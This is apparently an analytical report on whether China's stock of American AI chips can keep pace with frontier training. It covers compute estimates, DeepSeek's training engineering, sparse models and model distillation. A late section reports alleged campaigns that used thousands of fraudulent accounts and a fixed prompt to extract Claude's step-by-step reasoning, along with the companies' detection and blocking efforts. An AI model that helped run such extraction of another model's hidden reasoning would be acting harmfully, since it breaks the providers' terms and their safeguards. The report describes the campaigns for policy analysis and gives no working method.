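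A company that can't buy newer chips gains nothing from the second kind of progress, and removing it from the calculation raises the limit to about 11 months. In that time the pooled H800s would deliver 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4, but the company couldn't use them for anything else.

### Most of the computing happens outside the final run

A company developing a large model runs experiments at several sizes to decide what to train, generates synthetic data (text written by other models for training), restarts failed runs, and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu call the training of the released model, including its post-training, the final training run. They estimated what share of research and development spending on compute went to final training runs at three companies.

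| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are unusually good because both companies disclosed them before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. The cost of the final runs is less certain because Denain and Wu had to estimate it from each model's FLOP, the achieved share and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The final runs' share of MiniMax's spending also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. This is a slight underestimate because the total still includes research spending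 on those models.

Companies that follow the leaders may spend less on experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea and Z.ai's doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. MiniMax rents all its research computing and Z.ai most of it, so neither directly shows how a company divides up chips it owns.

These shares measure spending, which is roughly proportional to chip time. Final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips are idle more often during experiments. Chip time is the right measure for a company with a fixed number of chips, since a chip reserved for one team is unavailable to others even when idle.

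Post-training also takes more chip time per FLOP than pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which added reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total, 18% more than V3 alone. If pretraining ran at 35% of the chips' peak speed and the added training at 10%, the added training would have taken about 60% as many chip-hours as pretraining.

In a year, the pooled H800s could deliver about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at 35% of peak. An owner that divided chip time as these three companies did would use between 1.2 × 10^26 and 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP of that for final training runs. That is less than it took to train Grok 3, but enough to pretrain V4-Pro at least a dozen times. Serving users would also take a share of the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research.

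### How fast the requirement grows

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year (90% range of four to six times) since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The growth has come from using more chips at once, using faster chips and running them for longer. A company with a fixed stock of chips can only run them for longer, and typical training times have grown just 1.4-fold a year.

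Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is a reasonable starting point for estimating when a fixed pool falls short of one leading run. It was the largest known run when xAI released it in February 2025, and Epoch AI is more confident in its figure than in Grok 4's. At fivefold growth a year:

- A 90-day run on all the H800s at 35% of peak fell short in about January 2025. At 15% of peak it fell short six months earlier.
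- An 11-month run on all the H800s fell short in about November 2025.
- A 90-day run on every American chip in China, taken as one million H100-equivalents, fell short in about May 2026. Growth of four or six times a year moves this to August or April.

The last case is very generous to China because it assumes that the many weak H20s in the stockpile could work as well in one large training run as a million H100s.

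These dates depend on the estimate for Grok 3. If that estimate is ten times too high, each date moves back by about 17 months. Data centre sizes provide a separate check because they don't depend on guesses about particular models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and that the largest had 200,000 by February 2025. The 116,000 H800s would have been the world's largest cluster for a few months around the end of 2024, which agrees well with the January 2025 date.

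The trend probably overstates the latest runs. Extended to December 2026, it gives about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, twenty times what the H800s deliver in 90 days. The largest data centre now known, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and would yield 4 × 10^27 FLOP if all of it ran for 90 days at 35% of peak. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 there but also selling some of the site's capacity to Anthropic. Even if the largest run of 2026 came to only 10^27 FLOP, the pooled H800s would need more than nine months to match it.

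### Training one large model and keeping pace

The pooled H800s could have matched the compute used to train Grok 3 in about 100 days. If the compute used in leading runs grows fivefold each year, the same chips would need about 500 days to match a leading run one year later and nearly seven years to match one two years later. A stock large enough to train one leading model can therefore be much too small for its successors, even if no chips fail.

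Better algorithms let a fixed pool of chips train a better model each year, and some methods help companies that lag behind more than they help the leaders. But companies with growing fleets can use most of the same algorithms. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, and points out that a company that knows how a rival built its model still needs months to train its own. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, it rises by about 50% during a three-month training run.

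The leaders also have far more chips for the experiments that come before a final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is about 15 times the H800 pool and well above China's entire stock of American chips. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than a million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

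Training runs that were exceptional in 2025 are also becoming common. Grok 3 was the first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, an amount the pooled H800s could deliver in about a month. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

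## Training large models on slower and mixed chips

Chips run below their peak speed in training partly because they wait for data from other chips. After the 2022 export rule, Nvidia's chips for China had slower links between them, so Chinese engineers have put much of their effort into relying less on those links.

### How a model is split across chips

In each training step, the model predicts each next token in a large batch of text. The software then compares the predictions with the real tokens and calculates a small adjustment for every parameter, called a gradient. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, processed about 63 million tokens per step for most of its pretraining, which took more than 230,000 steps.

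V3 has 671 billion parameters. During training its chips stored about 12 bytes for each one, covering the parameter, its gradient and two running averages. That comes to 8 terabytes, enough to fill about 100 H800s before they store any intermediate results. Engineers therefore have to divide the model, and they have four main ways of doing it:

- In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and read different text. They combine their gradients at the end of the step.
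- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model, and each passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line.
- In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts, the blocks of parameters that a mixture-of-experts model chooses between. Each token's data travels to its experts and back in nearly every layer.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single table multiplication and merge their partial results in every layer.

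V3 used all of these except tensor parallelism. Its pipeline had 16 stages of 64 chips each, 1,024 in total, so the cluster of 2,048 chips had room for two. The table gives rough traffic figures calculated from V3's published dimensions.

| Way of splitting | What the chips exchange | Traffic per step |
|---|---|---|
| By expert | Each token's data, to 8 experts and back, in 58 layers | up to 1,250 TB across the cluster |
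| By copy of the model | Gradients and updated parameters | 2.7 TB each way |
| By layer | Results passed between two stages | 0.9 TB each way |

Data sent to and from the experts makes up by far the largest share of the traffic. V3 represents a token as 7,168 numbers, and it sends each number to an expert as one byte and gets it back as two. With eight experts, that makes 172 kilobytes per token per layer, and the same again when the gradients flow backward. In practice each chip could send about 40 gigabytes a second to other machines, so 2,048 chips would need about 15 seconds to move the 1,250 terabytes in a training step. The whole step took 20 seconds, so V3 would have taken far longer to train if the chips had calculated first and sent data afterwards.

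### DeepSeek's run on 2,048 H800s

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pretraining accounted for 2.664 million of them, which works out to 54 days. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the links between H800 chips in an eight-chip machine carry 400 gigabytes a second, against 900 for the H100. The network between machines was not slowed, and DeepSeek gave every chip its own 400-gigabit network card to make up some of the loss.

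**Arithmetic in 8 bits.** An H800 multiplies 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and they take half as much memory. But they are less precise, and a single very large value can cause large rounding errors in the numbers scaled with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for intermediate results and in blocks of 128 by 128 for parameters. The chip also keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test on tables of random numbers. To limit these errors, DeepSeek's software moves the total to a 32-bit register after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept attention and a few other sensitive operations in higher precision.

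In trials on two smaller models, the 8-bit version's training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. DeepSeek considered a full-scale comparison too expensive, so the time 8-bit arithmetic saved on V3 is unknown.

**Calculating while data is in transit.** DeepSeek found that communication between experts would take about as long as calculation, so chips that did one at a time would have spent about half their time waiting. Its schedule, called DualPipe, feeds text into the pipeline from both ends. Each chip then has one batch moving forward through the model and another moving backward, and can calculate on one while sending data for the other. DualPipe also shortens the idle periods when a pipeline fills and empties. With 16 stages, a standard schedule has 15 of these periods and DualPipe has seven, though they differ in length. Zhao and colleagues measured a step of 19.9 seconds,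 of which 14 were overlapped work and 2.1 were idle.

DualPipe has drawbacks. It keeps two copies of the parameters, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (15%) to move data, which leaves the matrix-multiplication hardware in those units idle. DeepSeek asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for moving data. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice* quotes Lee Kai-fu, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, as the source for the visit, but Lee did not say when it took place or what Huang and DeepSeek discussed.

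DeepSeek designed V3 to send less data between machines, because data moves about four times as fast inside one of these machines as between them. Each V3 layer has 256 experts spread over eight machines, and V3 chooses eight experts for each token, from at most four machines. The token crosses the network once for each destination machine, and the faster internal links carry copies to the right chips. This cuts traffic between machines by up to half, from 15 seconds of sending per step to under eight. Sending tokens out in 8 bits instead of 16, while keeping 16 for the return trip, had already saved a quarter. DeepSeek also tried a more compact number format, but converting to and from it could have added 50% to 100% to communication overhead.

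**Less memory for attention.** Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of which is a list of numbers. V3 compresses the key and value into one list of 512 numbers. While writing an answer, it stores only about 70 kilobytes per earlier token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This helps mainly with inference. In training, the savings came from also compressing the queries, recalculating some results instead of storing them, and storing others in 8 bits. DeepSeek gives no total for the memory saved, but it saved enough to avoid tensor parallelism, which would have put heavy traffic on the links that Nvidia had slowed.

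With all four methods, Zhao and colleagues put the chips' useful work at 39% to 44% of their 16-bit peak, depending on how the arithmetic in attention is counted. The simpler formula of six operations per active parameter per token gives 35%. Against the 8-bit peak, the share is about 20%. If three H800s did the work of one H100, as the 2023 estimate had it, H100s training V3 would have run at about 117% of their 16-bit peak, which is implausible even with 8-bit arithmetic.

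ByteDance overlapped communication with calculation at scale before DeepSeek did. *MegaScale* (2024), by ByteDance and Peking University, reports training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips at 55% of peak, 1.34 times the share achieved by Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. ByteDance also changed the model, the data pipeline and the network. Its model and DeepSeek's differ too much for the two percentages to show whose engineering was better.

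### What the published cost leaves out

DeepSeek estimated V3's training cost at $5.576 million by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said this covers only the final run and excludes earlier research and trials of model designs, algorithms and data. The total also excludes the cost of training an early version of DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs V3 learned from in post-training.

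*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a final training run may use a fifth or less of a development programme's compute, in line with the shares at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If V3's final run used a fifth, the whole programme took about 14 million chip-hours, worth $28 million at DeepSeek's rate. That would have kept all 2,048 chips busy for more than nine months.

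DeepSeek's network design could have linked 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited its cluster to just over two thousand.

### What changed in V4

*DeepSeek-V4* describes how the company dropped the four-machine limit in 2026. Its software now divides the experts into small waves and starts calculating on each wave as soon as its data arrives, while data for the next wave is still in transit. On both Nvidia and Huawei chips, this overlap made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong baselines without it, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as generating answers for reinforcement learning.

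DeepSeek also calculated how fast a link must be to avoid holding the chip back. In V4-Pro, sending a token to one expert and back takes three bytes for each of the token's numbers. The expert performs 18,432 operations on each number (six times its width of 3,072), or 6,144 per byte, so each gigabyte a second of link speed can keep up with about 6.1 trillion operations a second. V3's experts were 2,048 wide, which gives 4,096 operations per byte. V4-Pro also sends each token to six experts instead of eight, and using fewer, wider experts means that the chips do more work for every byte they send.

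At V4-Pro's ratio of computation to communication, an H800's 50-gigabyte-per-second network link can support about 300 trillion operations a second, less than a third of the chip's 16-bit peak. Nvidia's Blackwell racks link 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second each, enough for about 5,500 trillion operations a second per chip, which is more than a Blackwell chip can perform in 8 bits. Dropping the limit would therefore be much easier on Blackwell racks than on H800s.

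DeepSeek may have had such racks. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes an analysis that the researcher Will DePue published in November 2026. Some of a model's parameters keep the random starting values that a chip generated before training, and the pattern depends on the chip's layout. An H100 reproduced V3's surviving values, as expected given the H800's closely related design. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows in V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, and V4-Pro's pattern fits the Blackwell chips sold in 72-chip racks. For V4-Pro, DePue could not fully rule out an unusually configured AMD chip. The patterns also don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether the same chips did the training. Still, some of the apparent software improvement between V3 and V4 may come from better hardware. DeepSeek reportedly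 plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

### Joining different chips in one run

A company short of H800s might add its older A800s, which do about a third as much arithmetic, to the same training run. If 1,000 of each share the work equally, the H800s finish early and sit idle, so the pool is only as fast as 2,000 A800s, or about 640 H800s. The company would do better to use the 1,000 H800s alone.

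An uneven split avoids this, but memory limits how uneven it can be. An H800 has no more memory than the larger version of the A800, so it can't hold three times as many layers. Data parallelism works better because each type of chip can hold full copies of the model, and the faster type can process more text. Only the gradients then have to pass between the two groups, but the slower group has to be large enough to hold a whole copy.

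Mixing chips from different makers adds further problems because they use different links and software, and sometimes different number formats. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, has no native support for the 8-bit format DeepSeek trains in. Even adding up gradients across chips from different makers is difficult, according to *HetCCL* (2026), because the libraries that move data between chips are written for chips of a single kind.

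Chinese companies have worked for years on training models with slower and mixed chips. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei had published research on combining Nvidia's A100s with its older V100s and P100s and with Huawei's Ascends. American companies rarely combined chips this way because it was technically difficult and they doubted its reliability. The article gave no performance figures. It also mentioned a 2022 paper in which Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory trained language models with a method that might make up for a feature of the H100 that Chinese companies lacked.

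The best recent figure comes from *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* by Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) at Zettabyte AI. They first passed data between the two makes of chip through the machines' CPUs, then found a way to send it directly. The direct method reached up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system. But they tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which fit on a chip or two, so the result is weak evidence about a model 80 times that size with heavy mixture-of-experts traffic between chips.

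Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single large model across chips from several makers. Platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore send separate jobs to different types of chip, which is easier. A company with a mixed stock can keep its H800s together for the main run and use its other chips for experiments, testing and serving users.

### Joining distant sites

By the same traffic figures, two sites in different cities that each trained a full copy of V3 would have to exchange 2.7 terabytes in each 20-second step, or more than a terabit a second each way. V4's software halves the experts' gradient traffic by rounding the gradients to 16 bits. Splitting the model between layers, known as pipeline parallelism, would take only 0.9 terabytes each way per step, which would just fit on one 400-gigabit line. Splitting the experts between sites would send hundreds of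 terabytes over the same line, so each layer's experts have to stay at one site. *CrossPipe* (2025) compared the options and also found pipeline parallelism the most feasible between data centres.

American companies already train models across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the sites are not public. In Beijing, *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) connected several data centres of Huawei Ascend chips over an optical network that doesn't drop data. By computing while data travelled between sites, the system cut the share of time the pipeline sat idle by up to 79%, but this figure does not measure the speed of the whole run.

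China's American chips belong to many owners, which makes the problem harder. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points out that ordinary long-distance networks are slow and unreliable, and that separate institutions have firewalls and incompatible software that no single operator controls. A company with two well-connected sites of its own faces far fewer of these obstacles than a group of rivals.

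Post-training is easier to divide, because chips that generate answers don't have to exchange gradients and only need updated parameters from time to time. In *TensorHub* (2026), one data centre trained the model on Nvidia chips suited to training, while another generated answers on chips of the same generation suited to inference. At first, each chip in the second centre waited 7.8 seconds for new parameters. The developers then sent only one copy between the centres and had the other chips copy it locally, so only the first two chips had to wait, for 2.5 seconds. Owners of both H800s and H20s could similarly train on the H800s and generate answers on the H20s.

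### Alibaba's pooling of H20s

Alibaba has found a way to use fewer chips for inference. Customers use some of a cloud company's models only occasionally, and a chip reserved for one of these models sits idle between requests. Alibaba's system, Aegaeon, lets one chip serve several models and can switch between them partway through generating a response. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%* reports that the number of H20s fell from 1,192 to 213 in a test lasting several months on the company's model marketplace. Alibaba has since deployed the main techniques there (Alibaba Cloud, 2025).

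Alibaba's 82% saving came from a group of chips that had a lot of idle time. A popular model that already keeps its chips busy would save much less, and a training run would save nothing because it uses all its chips at once. For pretraining, the 979 chips Alibaba freed are equivalent to only about 147 H100s.

### What software can and can't remove

If chips take turns calculating and sending data, a training step takes the sum of the two times. If the two overlap perfectly, the step takes only as long as the longer one. Software can therefore make up for slow links almost completely as long as sending takes less time than calculating, which is why the cut to the H800's link speed slowed training so little. Once sending takes longer, slower links slow the run, and only a different model design or better hardware helps.

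Network links also limit how fast a model can generate text. Zhao and colleagues calculated a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens a second for each answer on a system with V3's network, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 1,200 on a Blackwell rack. Having the model guess a token ahead makes generation 1.8 times as fast, which closes only a small part of the gap. Generation speed matters more now that reinforcement learning depends on models writing long answers.

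Memory also limits training. Using smaller number formats and recalculating intermediate results both reduce the memory needed, but recalculation takes extra computation. The delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, said memory was its main bottleneck because each chip had less of it than an H800.

Better scheduling cannot reduce the arithmetic needed to train a given model on a given amount of text. DeepSeek's pretraining of V3 took 54 days. It would have taken 19 days if the chips had run at 100% of their 16-bit peak, and about 26 days, half the actual time, at the 70–75% that H100s reach on pure matrix multiplication. If every operation could run in 8 bits at that share of peak, pretraining would take about 13 days, a quarter of the actual time. Compute for leading models doubles about every five months, so these twofold and fourfold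 speedups would offset only five to ten months of growth.

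## Building models that need less compute

Chinese developers have also reduced the computation that training requires. They make mixture-of-experts models sparser, so each token uses a smaller share of the parameters. They improve an existing base model instead of pretraining a new one. They also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, so that part of the computation runs on someone else's chips.

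### Sparse models

Tencent's Hy4, released as a preview in August 2026, has 770 billion parameters and uses about 49 billion of them on each token. According to KultureGeek's *Tencent ouvre Hy4, un modèle IA de 770 milliards de paramètres*, 77 of its 78 layers each contain 256 experts, plus a shared one that every token uses. A router picks eight of the 256 for each token, or about 3%. The active share of the whole model is higher, at 6.4%, because the shared experts and attention calculations run for every token.

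Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash has 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active. Baidu pretrained it from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens, according to IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining comes to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter on every token, would have needed 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times as much. At 35% of peak speed, about 1,050 H800s could pretrain Ernie 5.5 Flash in 90 days. The dense model would need 21,000, nearly a fifth of all the H800s that China bought legally.

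Sparsity could have cut compute by at most a factor of twenty. A dense model with 280 billion parameters would probably perform better than Ernie 5.5 Flash, so the fair comparison is with a dense model that performs equally well. That model would have between 14 and 280 billion parameters. If it had 70 billion, for example, the saving would be fivefold.

The table applies the same formula to other recent models whose developers gave a token count.

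| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9.0% | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 770 billion | 49 billion | 6.4% | | |
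| Ernie 5.5 Flash (Baidu) | 280 billion | 14 billion | 5.0% | 33.5 trillion | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Hy4 flash (Tencent) | 224 billion | 12 billion | 5.4% | | |

GLM-5 has more than twice as many total parameters as GLM-4.5, but Z.ai used only about 55% more compute to train it, based on figures in the company's model card, *GLM-5*.

Sparsity reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the chips have to hold every expert in case a token needs it. Ernie 5.5 Flash takes up 280 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least four H800s even to answer a single user. Sparse models therefore suit the H20, which has ample memory but does arithmetic slowly.

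Tencent (2026) reports that its Hy4 flash model slightly outperforms the Hy4 preview with a quarter of the active parameters. Extra sparsity can't explain the gain, because about the same share of parameters is active in both models. For Hy4 flash, that share is 7.5% if the total excludes its 64 billion "Engram" parameters, which work as a lookup table. Tencent changed the attention and expert designs, and used reinforcement learning to halve the amount of text the model writes to finish a task. The comparison uses Tencent's own benchmark of everyday office work, and Tencent still recommends the full Hy4 for long software projects.

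### Reusing a base model

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 66.9 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, up from 46.2 for GLM-5.2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7. On AutomationBench it scored 48.2, up from 26.2 and the highest score in Z.ai's comparison. On ExploitGym, which asks a model to turn software flaws into working attacks, it solved 105 tasks in two hours, up from 29, though the best American model solved 216.

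Z.ai avoided another pretraining run by keeping its base model. A run the size of GLM-5's would occupy about 2,500 H800s for 90 days at 35% of peak, and the experiments needed to design a new model would take still more chips.

But post-training also needs compute. Z.ai credited GLM-5.3's gains to "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them". Environments here are simulated tasks that check the model's work automatically. Z.ai's model card doesn't include a figure for the compute. If chips run at 10% of peak performance in post-training and 35% in pretraining, post-training takes more chip time once it uses more than about 29% as many FLOP as pretraining.

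Baidu saves compute by reusing its pretraining. Wang's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single pretraining run that teaches a whole family of models with different numbers of layers, experts and active experts. Baidu then turned one of the smaller models into Ernie 5.1, which has about a third of Ernie 5.0's parameters. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* reports Baidu's claim that this cost 6% of what comparable models need. The figure is so low because Baidu had already paid for the heavy computing in the Ernie 5.0 run, so it is a poor guide to what a company starting from nothing would spend.

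Z.ai went further with GLM-5.4 in November 2026. Most language models pass each token through every layer once. GLM-5.4 passes it through 28 of GLM-5's layers twice, and the second pass refines the results of the first. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), Z.ai found that models trained this way from scratch did worse than ordinary ones given the same compute, so it adapted a finished base model instead. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the adaptation gave a noticeable improvement for about 10% more training compute.

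Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 performs on par with models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but it released the model without full benchmark results. Running the same 28 layers twice saves memory because the chips store them only once, but it adds arithmetic to every token. Inc. Russia reports that GLM-5.4 used 10–14% fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks, which offsets some of the extra arithmetic.

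Each additional release from the same base model reduces the pretraining compute per release by a smaller amount. Getting two releases from one pretraining run instead of one halves the compute per release, but going from four to five cuts each release's share only from 25% to 20% of the run. Post-training also works best on skills that a model can practise and a program can check, such as coding, while most of a model's general knowledge comes from pretraining.

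The companies' plans suggest they expect to reach this limit soon. Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Baidu pretrained Ernie 5.5 Flash from scratch and released it about six months after Ernie 5.1.

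### Distillation

In reinforcement learning, a model may write dozens of answers to a hard problem before one passes the check. If none passes, the model has little to learn from and the computing is largely wasted. A stronger model can supply a good worked solution immediately. Training the weaker model on that solution, as on any other text, takes far less computing than having it find one by trial and error. The developer also needs fewer human experts to write examples.

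Distillation is an ordinary technique that the leading companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But American companies object to rivals distilling their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that a competitor can acquire powerful capabilities this way with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them independently.

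The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has alleged involved 151 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, that would be about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text on which Baidu pretrained Ernie 5.5 Flash. Training a model of GLM-5's size on those tokens once would take about 1% of GLM-5's pretraining compute, so distillation on this scale replaces very little pretraining. It saves on post-training, where good data is scarce and expensive, and the answers are generated on chips outside China's stock.

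### Accusations and blocking

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It made larger claims in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic disrupted efforts by seven Chinese laboratories and named Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among them.

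Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the 151 million exchanges, made between May and July through more than 3,500 accounts, to operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic inferred a single coordinated effort because the accounts all used the same fixed prompt, meant to extract Claude's step-by-step reasoning. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had quietly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude.

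Two days before that report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA alleged that six companies had systematically mined American models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, since 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. VOA reported that OpenAI had linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models.

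Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, telling China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's improvement to post-training, which neither confirms nor rules out distillation, because post-training is where a company would normally use distilled answers.

Anthropic's figures are counts of requests, so they don't show how much any Chinese model improved as a result. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before restricting AI models in response.

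Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, doubts that distillation is the main factor. In *GLM-5.3*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects on the day of the model's release, he argues that a company cannot distil reinforcement learning environments, the systems that run them at scale or the algorithms that combine them. This is a good argument about GLM-5.3, but it doesn't settle how much distilled data helped a model start from a higher level.

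American export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out, so the companies have mostly had to defend themselves. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks accounts more strictly and shares what it finds with other companies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction*. It has also changed its products and models to make their answers less useful for training.

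The blocking seems to be partly working. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that it had slowed both companies and contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5. If they are right, distillation mattered more than Lambert thought. One of the sources said Moonshot had switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions had become attractive sources of training data. The two companies blocking distillation can therefore make it harder, but they can't stop it while comparable models remain open to it.

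Chinese laboratories can also make up for some of what they lose by buying from American data companies. Lambert reports that these sales may include the same reinforcement-learning environments that American laboratories use, though the size of the trade is very uncertain.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, told VOA that the blocking would mainly affect post-training for interim releases, while limits on computing power would have more effect on the big pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Distillation could replace only a small share of pretraining text, which supports his view.

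### Why efficient companies still want more chips

*Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*, an article on the Beijing city government's website, cites industry insiders who credit Z.ai with improving through better algorithms and engineering instead of "brute-force scaling." However, Z.ai's model card for GLM-5 calls scaling "still one of the most important ways" to improve a model, which suggests that efficiency gains do not replace the need for chips.

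Tencent is scaling up too. The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* reports that the company's capital spending rose 176% in a year to 52.8 billion yuan, and that Hy5 will be larger than Hy4.

Efficiency gives a company with few chips a lasting advantage only if its rivals can't copy it. If a rival has 15 times as many chips and both companies adopt a method that triples what each chip can achieve, the rival is still 15 times ahead. Chinese companies make copying easy because they publish many of their methods and often release their models' parameters. The idea behind GLM-5.4 goes back to a 2018 paper on the Universal Transformer. Export controls might push Chinese engineers to find such methods sooner, but that gives them a lead of months, and only if American companies haven't already found the same methods in private.

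Cheaper models can also increase the demand for chips. Tencent says a task costs a thirteenth as much on Hy4 flash as on the Hy4 preview, so the total cost rises if people run more than 13 times as many tasks. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports that Tencent's WorkBuddy agent already processes 100 trillion tokens a day. Much of this is probably text that the system has already processed and stored, which takes very little compute to reuse. If that were true of 90% of the tokens, and Hy4 flash handled the rest at two operations per active parameter for each token, WorkBuddy would use about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. At that rate, it would use as much compute in 12 days as Baidu needed to pretrain Ernie 5.5 Flash.

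There are signs of strained inference capacity elsewhere. KrASIA reports that within an hour of GLM-5.3's release, customers who remembered a scramble over Kimi K3 tried to reserve capacity from Z.ai. GLM-5.4 generates up to 200 tokens a second in quiet periods but only 70 to 80 in busy ones. DeepSeek raised its prices in August and began charging different rates at peak and off-peak times. It may have wanted more revenue, but a company with plenty of idle chips has less reason to steer customers towards quiet hours.

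If a company has a fixed stock of chips, each chip that serves customers is unavailable for training. A good new model attracts more customers, so it leaves fewer chips for training the next one.

### What a follower can skip

Chinese companies may need less compute than American ones because they are following them. A follower can start with the approaches that worked for the pioneer, without having to spend compute on all the experiments that failed, and can distil the pioneer's model. It can also concentrate on fewer uses. Lambert suspects that GLM-5.3 is narrower than its American competitors and points out that Z.ai's flagship models have not handled images, which makes them easier to train.

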